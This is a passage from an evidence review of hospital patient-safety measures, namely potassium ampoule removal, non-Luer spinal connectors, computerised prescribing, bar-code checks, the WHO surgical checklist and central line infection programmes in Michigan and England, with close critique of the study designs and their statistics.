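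It is harder to establish whether fewer patients died than whether the ampoules were removed. Leape and Berwick wrote in 2005 that deaths had fallen, citing the Joint Commission's count of serious events. In *Glut of medication errors focuses pharmacists on event reporting*, a Joint Commission official also credited the 1998 warning with a substantial decrease. But hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data* (2015) warns that the reports cover only a small proportion of events and cannot support conclusions about trends. Lankshear and colleagues did not measure deaths.

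Recent figures from England are somewhat reassuring. Hospitals there must report "never events", errors so preventable that they should not happen, which include picking up strong potassium by mistake. NHS England (2026) provisionally counted 403 never events in the year to March 2026, none of them of that type. Without a comparable count from before 2002, nobody can say how many lives removing strong potassium has saved, but it very probably saved some, since the fatal mistake requires an ampoule within reach.

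### The spinal connector

Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors give into a vein. If somebody injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord, the patient almost always dies. The mistake is possible because some patients with leukaemia also need a different drug injected into that fluid, and for decades the syringes for both drugs had the same fitting, the Luer connector. Noble and Donaldson trace the problem back to vincristine's first use in the 1960s in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* (2010). The World Health Organization has counted 55 cases worldwide since 1968, many of them despite warning labels.

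In January 2001 a leukaemia patient in Nottingham received vincristine in the spine and died. In April an inquiry recommended better training, separate prescription charts, clearer labels and a new spinal needle that would not accept a syringe meant for a vein, according to Patient Safety Learning's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*. The health service's deadline for completing the change to the new needle was 31 January 2025, nearly 24 years later.

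The delay had more to do with supply than with ignorance. The British government had made eliminating these deaths a target in 2000, and *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that a hospital in Adelaide had a prototype of an incompatible connector by 2002. Hospitals could remove a drug from their cupboards themselves, but they needed manufacturers to supply new needles. In 2009 and 2011, the National Patient Safety Agency told English hospitals to switch, with target dates in 2012 and 2013, but only once suitable devices existed. Until then, hospitals were to record the old connectors as a risk and take extra precautions.

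NHS England's *Non-Luer spinal (intrathecal) devices for chemotherapy* (2014) shows how much had to be ready. Hospitals needed spinal needles in eight widths and a range of lengths, and matching syringes, filters, taps and pressure gauges. There were three rival designs, and each needed tests for leaks and bacteria. Some syringes failed the bacterial tests until pharmacists received exact instructions for capping them. Testers also found that a syringe of one design could still attach to a standard cannula, the sort of connection the alerts were supposed to prevent.

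The new needles also had to satisfy doctors. In a 2012 evaluation, doctors complained of a poor feel as the needle entered the spine, and more injections failed because of the equipment. Critics replied that the needles differed in ways unrelated to the connector. A second evaluation, in 2013, found that in over 70% of assessments doctors would use even the lowest-ranked needle again. A maternity unit that used about 700 of the new needles saw no significant rise in failed injections. By January 2014, about 80 English trusts had introduced at least some of the new devices.

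An international standard could have settled the choice between designs, but it was repeatedly delayed and came out only in 2016. The first compliant products reached the market in 2017. According to NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024), gaps in the range and fragile supply then held hospitals back for several more years. The 2024 alert set a firm deadline and threatened regulatory action. When the deadline arrived, NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* credited the 2024 alert with significantly improving the supply of products. It still let hospitals declare compliance while using old connectors for procedures that had no suitable replacement, if senior managers approved and somebody checked each year for a new product. Nobody had been in charge of the manufacturers, the standards body and the hospitals together, and each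 had reasons to wait for the others.

Rules seem to have protected English patients in the meantime. The government issued guidance on spinal chemotherapy in 2001 and updated it in 2003 and 2008. NHS England said in 2014 that no hospital in England had reported one of these incidents since 2001, though deaths continued in Europe and elsewhere. Most of that record came before the new connectors were widely used, so they can't explain it. Luck may explain part of it, because the error is rare even without good precautions.

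Some hospitals found a simpler technical fix, supplying vincristine in a small drip bag instead of a syringe. A bag needs a drip line and holds more fluid than anyone would expect to inject into a spine. Australia's hospital pharmacists recommended the change while spinal connectors were still prototypes. One worry was that vincristine might leak out of the vein and damage surrounding tissue, but CancerNetwork reports that one team gave more than 1,300 doses this way without a leak. The team's nurses stayed beside the patient for the five minutes each dose took, so the method still relied on human attention to prevent leaks, but not to prevent a fatal injection into the spine.

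The connector is useful for more than vincristine. The 2024 alert cites reports of a muscle relaxant and other drugs meant for veins being put into epidural tubes, which lie close to the spinal cord. But the connector does not make the error impossible, because a spinal syringe filled with the wrong drug will still fit the spinal needle.

### Prescribing by computer

Most drug errors involve more common mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a prescription for penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Hospitals can't lock away every drug that could hurt somebody. Computerised prescribing tackles these errors in two ways. Doctors fill in a form on a screen, which eliminates bad handwriting and can require a dose and a route. The software may also check the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs and against usual dose limits, and show a warning. Unlike the form,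 the warning works only if the doctor pays attention.

The best-known early study, *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors* (Bates, Leape and colleagues, 1998), compared wards at a Boston hospital before and after the hospital installed a computerised order-entry system. It counted serious errors that nobody caught in time, and separated those that injured a patient from those that could have but did not.

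| Per 1,000 days of patient care | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious errors that nobody caught | 10.7 | 4.9 | down 55% |
| Errors that could have injured a patient but did not | 6.0 | 1.0 | down 84% |
| Errors that did injure a patient | 4.7 | 3.9 | down 17% |

About six-sevenths of the 55% fall that made the system famous came from errors that had not hurt anybody, and the fall in injuries could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.37). Like the oximeter trials, the study may have been too small to detect a change in the rarest and worst outcomes. The software may also have been better at catching errors that would have done no harm. The study had no comparison hospital for its main result, so the fall may have been part of a longer trend. The 81% reduction that Leape and Berwick listed for computerised ordering in their 2005 review was also a reduction in errors,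 not injuries.

A children's hospital in Pittsburgh then reported that more patients died after it installed a commercial system. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. Their death rate was 2.8% in the 13 months before the change and 6.6% in the five months after it. Adjusted for how ill the children were, the odds of death were about three times as high after the change as before.

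The researchers attributed the result more to how the hospital worked than to faulty warnings. Staff had previously written orders while a sick child was still on the way, but the new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered. Doctors and nurses also spent time at the computer that they would have spent at the bedside. The hospital had made the switch in six days and had moved its drugs to a central pharmacy at about the same time.

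This was a before-and-after study with a short second period, so other changes may have contributed to the deaths. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that after a children's hospital in Seattle installed the same company's product, mortality in its intensive care unit went from 4.2% to 3.5%, a change that could be due to chance. Seattle had ready-made sets of orders for intensive care, which Pittsburgh lacked. The two studies covered different groups of children, but together they suggest that the danger came mainly from the way Pittsburgh introduced the software.

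American hospitals adopted these systems widely after 2009, when the government began paying them to. The results disappointed even Bates, who led the Boston study. In *Two Decades Since To Err Is Human* (2018), he and Singh wrote that the software's checks were not delivering the earlier benefits and, as hospitals were using them, might be having no effect at all.

### Bar codes, workarounds and ignored alerts

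A correctly prescribed drug can still go to the wrong patient. With bar-code checks, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging before giving a dose, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the prescription. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, had observers watch nurses give 14,041 doses in a Boston hospital that was introducing the system ward by ward. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on wards without bar codes and 6.8% on wards with them. Errors that might have injured a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses. The researchers did not measure actual injuries.

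The system also sent each prescription straight to the nurse's electronic drug chart, so nobody had to copy it by hand. Staff made copying errors in 6.1% of prescriptions on wards without the system and in none on wards with it. The hospital had removed the task in which those errors occurred, whereas scanning added a task that nurses had to do for every dose.

Nurses do not always carry out the bar-code check as its designers intended. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals and identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on trolleys or door frames, where they were easier to scan than the wristband of a sleeping patient. The computer recorded a successful check even though nobody had checked the patient. Nurses also overrode the system's warnings for 10.3% of the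 drugs they recorded.

Bates and Singh suggest that people use workarounds to save time, partly because they may not appreciate the safety benefit. Koppel and colleagues put more weight on equipment problems, and list 31 causes of workarounds, including torn wristbands, smudged codes, flat batteries and weak wireless signals. If a scanner fails while a patient is in pain, a nurse has good reason to give the drug anyway, and better training would do little to prevent such failures.

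Doctors ignore warnings even more often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these decisions were sensible, because the software often warned about trivial risks or drugs the patient had already taken safely. But useless warnings can make doctors pay less attention to important ones, as happens with alarms in intensive care.

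The software also fails to warn about many dangerous orders. In a test that American hospitals take, staff enter orders for imaginary patients, based on errors that have injured or killed real ones, and see whether their system warns them. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) found in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* that the average score rose from 54% to 66% over that period. Their systems therefore still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. If doctors also overrode half of the warnings they got, the software would stop only about a third of dangerous orders (0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33). That is a rough guess, since doctors may override serious warnings less often. Many hospitals know little about how safe their software is. BMJ Group reports a 2025 survey of English health service organisations in which 70% of 14,848 digital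 tools of all kinds had no documented safety assurance.

One response is to block the prescription instead of only warning about it. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an almost complete block, involving 1,981 clinicians. The block applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians gave up the second drug in 57% of cases, against 13.5% in the comparison group. But four patients had to wait for a treatment they needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Removing concentrated potassium from general wards rarely gets in the way of good care, because hardly anyone there needs it in a hurry. The two drugs in this trial, by contrast, are usually a bad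 combination but sometimes the right one, and the software could not identify the exceptions.

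## The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, which led to a checklist of 19 items that surgical teams confirm aloud at three points in an operation. The teams decide how to handle exceptions. The checklist is an almost purely institutional fix, since it changes a routine and needs little new equipment. It also ranks low in the hierarchy of safety measures, because a team can skip it or recite it without thinking. Thousands of hospitals adopted it after a 2009 study in which deaths fell by almost half, and researchers have since argued about how much of that fall was real.

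### The three pauses

| Pause | When | What the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient's identity, consent, operation and marked site; a working pulse oximeter; allergies; risks to breathing; preparation for heavy blood loss |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everybody's name and role; the patient, site and operation again; the difficulties that surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each expect; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display |
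| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The name of the operation for the record; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

The checklist might work in two ways. Some items catch omissions. For example, antibiotics given shortly before the first cut prevent wound infections, and a team that has to confirm aloud that the patient received them may discover that nobody gave any. Other items make the team talk. If the surgeon warns of heavy bleeding, the anaesthetist can prepare for it, and people who have introduced themselves may be quicker to speak up when something looks wrong.

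If the checklist works mainly by catching omissions, it should prevent the complications its items address and help most where staff often forget those steps. If it works mainly by improving communication, it could reduce complications of every kind, even in hospitals where staff rarely forget a step.

A checklist can reveal an omission without getting it corrected. *The application of evidence-based measures to reduce surgical site infections* describes Swedish operating theatres where the time out reminded staff about antibiotics that nobody had given. But staff rarely told the surgeon when a dose was still incomplete. Surgeons who did hear of bad timing generally went ahead anyway, and the checklist gave no one the power to stop the operation.

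### The eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a rural district of Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms for the study. The researchers first recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients having non-cardiac surgery. Local leaders then introduced the checklist over a week to a month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The researchers followed another 3,955 patients, starting in the first week of use.

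The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, although the change was statistically significant at only three. The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service launched a national programme within weeks.

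The study had no comparison hospitals. Haynes and his colleagues argued that a long-term trend was unlikely to produce so large a change in under a year, and noted that complication and death rates in a large American surgical database had barely changed during 2007. This is a fair argument against a trend explaining the whole change, but a trend could still explain part of it. A later study, included in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), found that Auckland's results improved throughout 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist.

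People may also work more carefully when they know somebody is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results did not depend on whether an observer was in the operating room, but even when no observer was present, staff could know that their hospital was trying out a checklist.

The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps, including the use of an oximeter, timely antibiotics and a sponge count. Teams did all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. Timely antibiotic use rose from 56% to 83% overall, and from 30% to 96% at one hospital in a poorer country. Wound infections at that hospital fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist helps teams catch omissions.

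The results at one hospital in a richer country are harder to explain. Its teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could have caused the drop, but so could chance, an existing trend or the teams' knowledge that they were being studied. The researchers could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings, so they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

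### Ontario

Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and all of them had introduced one by that September. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital when it had started using one and obtained usable data for 101. They compared two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before the checklist was introduced and the other starting three months after. The first periods included 109,341 operations and the second 106,370.

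| After adjustment for differences between patients | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Had a complication within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

Neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. By the first half of 2013, well after the operations in the study, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals were reporting 99% or 100%.

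Because few of these patients died, an odds ratio of 0.91 means roughly a 9% fall in the risk of death. Given the interval, the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, but not with the fall of nearly half in the eight hospitals. They also conflict with the pooled estimate from three earlier before-and-after studies, which was a 43% reduction in deaths with a lower bound of 24%.

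Given this interval, the checklist may still have been useful. A fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the second period, a large benefit for a few minutes of conversation per operation. By the approximation used earlier for oximeters, researchers would need about 300,000 operations in each period to detect a fall of that size reliably, but only about 7,000 to detect a halving. Ontario therefore had ample data to test the original claim but too little to detect a modest fall reliably. The interval also accounts only for chance. If deaths after surgery were already falling, as they tend to, some of the 9% fall would have happened without the checklist.

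Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Urbach and colleagues point out that with thousands of hospitals adopting the checklist, many will improve by chance, and those hospitals are more likely to publish their results.

### The critics and Urbach's answer

Atul Gawande, a surgeon, had worked on the 2009 study and written a popular book about checklists. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he objected that the Ontario study was too small and that three months was too soon to look for an effect. He also thought that many surgical teams were not using the checklist. To him, the study resembled a drug trial in which nobody knew whether the patients had taken the drug. Hospitals in Britain had reported almost universal use after a similar order, but when researchers watched, teams completed the critical elements in 9% of cases.

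Two surgeons who had led Toronto's part in the 2009 study joined two Scottish officials in a second reply, Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*. They pointed out that nobody audited the hospitals' reports. They wrote that even at Urbach's institution, colleagues had to keep reminding some surgeons to take the exercise seriously. They also worried that the large number of day-surgery and short-stay cases could hide a benefit in riskier operations.

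That last worry does not fit the data. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients admitted to hospital and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency cases. These are relative falls of 8% and 9%, about the same as for all patients together. The reply also wrongly presented a p-value of 0.07 as 93% confidence that 70 people had died because their surgeons did not use the checklist. The p-value means that if the checklist did nothing, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time, which does not give the probability that the checklist works.

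The complaint about timing is stronger, but it also applies to the study that made the checklist famous. The Ontario researchers started counting three months after each hospital began using the checklist, whereas Haynes and his co-authors started in the first week. In Ontario, longer and shorter periods gave similar results, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it later. Gawande replied that a few operating rooms with eager leaders can change in weeks, while a whole province can't. He may well be right, but then the result from the eight hospitals was not a good guide to what a government order would achieve.

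In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied that their critics were attacking the same methods used in the studies those critics admired. They said experts had offered many reasons why Ontario had failed to get the checklist's benefit, but few had considered that the benefit might have been much smaller all along. They argued that the checklist's items could not together halve deaths, and that earlier research suggested even perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Canadian hospitals had also used oximeters as standard for decades and had long had to mark the site of an operation. The researchers argued for testing safety measures in randomised trials, as medicine tests treatments.

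### Norway, Scotland and South Carolina

Norwegian researchers ran a trial that introduced the checklist in stages across five surgical specialties at two hospitals. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. The death rate was 1.6% without it and 1.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies by de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), describes a serious flaw in the trial. Of the operations that should have had the checklist, the trial's researchers excluded the 25.6% in which the team did not comply with it. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to do badly, so excluding these operations makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

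If the other 74.4% of patients had a complication rate of 11.5%, the omitted quarter would need a rate of roughly 44% to bring the average back up to 19.9%. That seems too high, so the omission probably exaggerated the benefit but did not account for all of it. The trial also covered only five specialties, the patients in the two phases differed, and staff knew which phase they were in. It is better evidence than a plain before-and-after study, but weaker than readers might expect from a randomised trial.

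Scotland's health service introduced the checklist over several years from 2008, with a local champion at every hospital and continuing checks on its use. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during the programme, according to *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate between two sceptics and two supporters (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues). Patients admitted without surgery had no such improvement, which is evidence against a general rise in the quality of care. Other improvements in surgery could also have contributed, however, and the checklist was only one part of a wider safety programme.

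Scotland's success and Ontario's failure look more alike when we compare how quickly surgical deaths fell. Gawande reported that Scotland's surgical death rate had been flat for three years and then fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year. Ontario's fell by 0.06 points between two periods whose midpoints were about nine months apart. Scotland's decline became convincing because it continued for years. Ontario's might have continued too, or it might have been due to chance or a trend that had already begun, but two short periods are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

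In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme of coaching, team training and support from their peers. Those that completed it had 22% fewer deaths after inpatient surgery, while the others did not improve, but the programme had no overall effect on deaths across the state. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme probably differ from those that don't, and might have improved anyway. In the 2019 debate, Haynes and Gawande accepted that such studies may partly select for the teams most able to improve, but argued that even motivated teams need a tool. They also cited surveys in which the hospitals with the largest gains in teamwork had the largest falls in mortality. That fits the idea that communication matters, though a well-run hospital might improve its teamwork and mortality for other reasons.

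### Larger effects in poorer countries

Most studies of the checklist in poorer countries have found a benefit. In the review by de Jager and colleagues, complications fell significantly in five of six studies in poorer countries and five of 14 in richer ones. Deaths fell significantly in three of four studies in poorer countries and none of 13 in richer ones. The review probably overstates the contrast slightly, because the reviewers attributed to Jordan a fall in deaths that the 2009 study had reported in a high-income country, and they counted a Dutch study as showing no fall although its adjusted result was significant.

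In *Implementation Strategies and the Uptake*, White, Peven and colleagues pooled results from low- and middle-income countries and estimated that the checklist was associated with 23% fewer deaths, 44% fewer complications and 56% fewer infections. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and many had no comparison group, so unrelated improvements over time and selective publication may have inflated the figures. In one randomised trial of 700 patients in India, 10% died without the checklist and 5.7% died with it, although the overall complication rate did not fall significantly.

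A larger effect in poorer countries makes sense if the checklist mainly catches omissions. Where patients often go without antibiotics, a reminder can prevent many infections, but it does little where nearly everybody already gets them. Another possible explanation is that more complications leave more room for improvement of any kind.

Getting hospitals to use the checklist is also harder in these countries. In 2011 the WHO tried to introduce it nationwide in 15 African countries, but after a year only one hospital in all 15 had adopted it. Later data showed that surgical teams used it in under 30% of operations in low-income countries, where hospitals have the most to gain from it, and in almost 90% in high-income countries.

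### What video recordings show

English auditors could look in the cupboard to check whether a ward had removed its potassium, but a completed checklist form doesn't show whether anybody said the checks aloud. Some hospitals now record operations on video, so researchers can compare the form with what the team did.

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) compared staff reports with video recordings of 212 operations on blood vessels at a Belgian hospital. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items in the time out, but the recordings showed them completing 46.8%. In about one in eight operations, they never started the time out. The patient's name was the only item for which the reports roughly matched the video. The study appeared in the *World Journal of Surgery* under the title "Mind the Gap", and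 the maker of the recording system has published a summary of the figures.

More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time out or to complete it thoroughly. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) attribute this to weak leadership and to the hierarchy of the operating room, where junior staff follow the surgeon's example. They also note that hospital audits often rely on a member of the same team, who may feel pressure to report good compliance.

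Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, found almost the same gap in 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The electronic record showed 89% of items as done, but the video showed 47%. All 45 teams carried out a sign in and a time out, so an auditor who checked only whether the pauses took place would have recorded full compliance. The time out had eight items and typically lasted about 40 seconds.

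The Danish researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse's silent check of the patient's allergies would not have counted, even though it protected the patient from that error just as well. The video figures may therefore understate how many checks staff made. They are a better measure of how much the team talked, which was half the purpose of the checklist.

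Some hospitals do better. At a Swiss university hospital, researchers in the room saw teams complete nearly every time-out item 96% to 100% of the time, according to *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*. However, in a fifth of the observations, someone on the team openly acknowledged the observers, and people who know they are being watched may read the list more carefully. Research on patient outcomes seldom shows how well teams completed the checklist, since only 38% of the 300 studies in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) described how teams completed it at all.

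### Whether poor use explains the null results

Low fidelity is a plausible reason for Ontario's disappointing result. The hospitals reported their own compliance, and the Belgian and Danish recordings show how misleading such reports can be. Urbach and colleagues also listed inadequate use as a possible cause. But nobody measured fidelity in Ontario's operating rooms at the time, so the explanation can't be tested there.

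Supporters of the checklist have also applied this explanation unevenly. In the eight-hospital study, teams still missed at least one of the six measured steps for 43% of patients after the checklist was introduced, yet the study became famous. If incomplete use can explain a null result, it should also raise doubts about how the checklist could have produced such a large effect.

The most direct evidence that thorough use of the checklist matters comes from a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed it in 39% of operations. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death for those patients were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist. Patients with a partly completed checklist did no better than before, and those with none did worse. But teams may have left checklists incomplete because they were rushing to operate on very sick patients. Urbach and colleagues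 think this probably explains much of the difference.

Poor use of the checklist does not easily reconcile the original claim with Ontario's results. If the checklist really cut deaths by 47% in the eight hospitals and Ontario's teams got half that benefit, deaths in Ontario should have fallen by about 24%, which is still outside the interval. The benefit might not shrink in proportion to how poorly the checklist is used, since a team that rushes through it in 40 seconds may get none of the benefit of talking, but an effect that disappears so easily is a weak basis for a national mandate.

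A fair test would set a standard for using the checklist in advance and film surgical teams to see whether they meet it. It would also randomly assign hospitals to receive either an order to use the checklist or the same order with training and support. Without such a test, the most reasonable conclusion is that the checklist probably prevents some complications, mostly where staff often miss basic steps. Nobody has shown that it halves deaths in hospitals where staff already perform those steps.

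For a government deciding whether to make the checklist compulsory, poor use counts as part of the policy's effect. The Ontario study measured what happened when hospitals had to report using a checklist but did not have to train their teams, which is the policy many governments would adopt. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Leape recommended in an accompanying editorial that governments pay for local efforts to adapt the list and train whole teams in it, instead of ordering hospitals to adopt it.

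## Central line infections in Michigan and England

Ten years before Leape gave that advice, intensive care units in Michigan were following something like it for a much smaller task than a whole operation. The task was preventing infections from central lines, the tubes doctors place in a large vein to give drugs to very sick patients and monitor them. Infections fell so far that the programme became the patient safety movement's best-known success. England then tried to repeat it in more than 200 units and ended with almost the same infection rate as Michigan, but units still waiting to join had been improving just as fast.

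### How lines cause infections, and how to prevent them

Skin keeps bacteria out of the blood, but a central line, a tube passed through the skin into a large vein, keeps a hole open for days. Bacteria from the patient's skin or the doctor's hands can enter when the tube is inserted, and more can enter whenever somebody connects a drip or takes blood through it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, estimated that central lines caused 80,000 bloodstream infections and as many as 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

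The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already recommended ways to prevent these infections. Pronovost's team picked five that seemed to do the most good and to be the easiest to adopt. The five were washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers (a gown, gloves, cap and mask for the doctor and a large drape over the patient), avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing any line the patient no longer needs.

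Chlorhexidine and sterile barriers are technical fixes. Once they are in use, the disinfectant kills bacteria and the drape keeps them away from the line, even if the doctor is tired or distracted. Removing an unneeded line ranks even higher in the hierarchy of safety measures because it eliminates the hazard, but someone has to consider every day whether the line is still needed.

According to *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), there is no serious doubt that the five practices work. The difficulty was getting hospitals to use them. When the Michigan programme began in October 2003, only 13 of its 67 hospitals put chlorhexidine in the kits doctors used to insert lines. In April 2004 the organisers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives with the evidence for chlorhexidine and asked them to stock it. Six weeks later, 56 hospitals stocked it and 43 had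 it on the carts that held line equipment.

### What the Michigan units did

Pronovost's team at Johns Hopkins University ran the programme, called Keystone, with the state's hospital association. The 103 units that supplied data had 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. Before the units did anything about central lines, they started the Comprehensive Unit-based Safety Program, a set of routines meant to change how staff think and behave. A doctor and a nurse in each unit learned how errors arise and taught their colleagues. Staff answered surveys about safety in their unit and tried to learn from one mishap a month. A senior hospital executive joined the team. Staff also wrote down goals for each patient every day.

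Each unit set up a cart with all the supplies for central lines, so staff didn't have to search for items such as drapes or go without them. A checklist covered the recommended practices. If a doctor skipped one, colleagues were to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. This gave the list a force that the surgical checklist lacked in the Swedish operating theatres. On daily rounds, staff discussed whether each patient still needed a line.

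Infection control staff, who worked independently of the units, counted the infections. Each team received its infection count every month and its rate every quarter, and could compare itself with other teams. The units also met at workshops every six months and talked by telephone between them. Dixon-Woods, Pronovost and others later proposed that this contact produced much of the improvement. In their account, no unit wanted to lag behind its peers, and staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve together. The organisers mostly used persuasion, but occasionally threatened sanctions against units that fell behind. This explanation is plausible, but it was developed afterwards, and nobody had observed the units at the time to check it.

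The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 line-days after 16 to 18 months (a line-day is one patient with a line for one day). After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues put the reduction at 66%. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, though infections were not eliminated. A typical unit had only about 500 line-days in a quarter. At the final average rate of 1.4, it would expect 0.7 infections per quarter and, by chance, would have none in about half of all quarters ($e^{-0.7} \approx 0.5$).

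### How much of the fall Keystone caused

Keystone was a before-and-after study, but 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data, mostly because they had started work immediately. The missing data probably did not create the result, since the 53 units with continuous data improved at least as much. More seriously, the study had no comparison units, and nobody watched doctors insert lines to check whether they followed the five practices.

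Pronovost and his co-authors argued that researchers had not seen similarly large falls outside Michigan in the same period. Dixon-Woods and colleagues, however, cite an analysis of 20 years of data in which line infections fell sharply from 1990. American intensive care units had an estimated 43,000 line infections in 2001 and 18,000 in 2009. Some of the fall after 2001 may be due to hospitals that copied Keystone, but one state's programme can't account for most of it.

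A randomised trial tested the same methods in 45 American units outside Keystone. One group of hospitals started the programme in March 2007 and the other in October. By the last quarter of that year, infections per 1,000 line-days had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 in the early group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the late group. The adjusted rate was 81% lower in the early group (confidence interval 43% to 94%). The unadjusted difference was only 38%, because the early group happened to start with a higher rate. After a year of the programme, the late group's rate was also below 1. The trial is good evidence that the programme could reduce infections faster than they were already falling, although it was not an independent test, because Pronovost was one of the investigators.

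The evidence on deaths is weaker. Researchers compared patients aged 65 or over in 95 Michigan hospitals with similar patients in 364 hospitals in the surrounding region. In the period from 13 to 22 months after Keystone was introduced, the odds of dying in hospital were 24% lower than before in Michigan and 16% lower in the other hospitals. About two-thirds of Michigan's improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway. The extra improvement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but the units had also worked on pneumonia and communication, so fewer line infections may explain only part of it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues add that deaths within 30 days, which include deaths soon after discharge, did not fall significantly faster in Michigan.

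### England tries to match the result

The National Patient Safety Agency, which had issued the English potassium alert, ran its version, Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. Of the 223 intensive care units in England, 215 sent in data, including 196 adult units. The organisers introduced the programme to four groups of units in turn, but did not randomise the order.

Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013) reported in *'Matching Michigan'* that the rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 line-days to 1.48, close to Michigan's 1.4. Julian Bion, the programme's clinical lead, told Infection Control Today that it was "a very impressive result". If every unit had started at once, the study would have appeared to replicate Keystone.

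Units joined the programme in stages, and each new group started with an infection rate close to the rate the previous group had reached after training, so the waiting units must have been improving without the programme. Infection rates also did not fall faster once a group had trained. Infections that patients had picked up before intensive care, which the programme did not target, declined in parallel with those acquired in the units.

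Some of the waiting units may have copied the programme, since its materials were on a public website and the Michigan work was well known in the field. Copying is a less likely explanation for the decline outside intensive care, which looks more like the rising tide that Chen and colleagues describe. But the evidence from outside intensive care is weak, because only about 200 of the 1,092 infections began there and nobody counted line-days on the ordinary wards.

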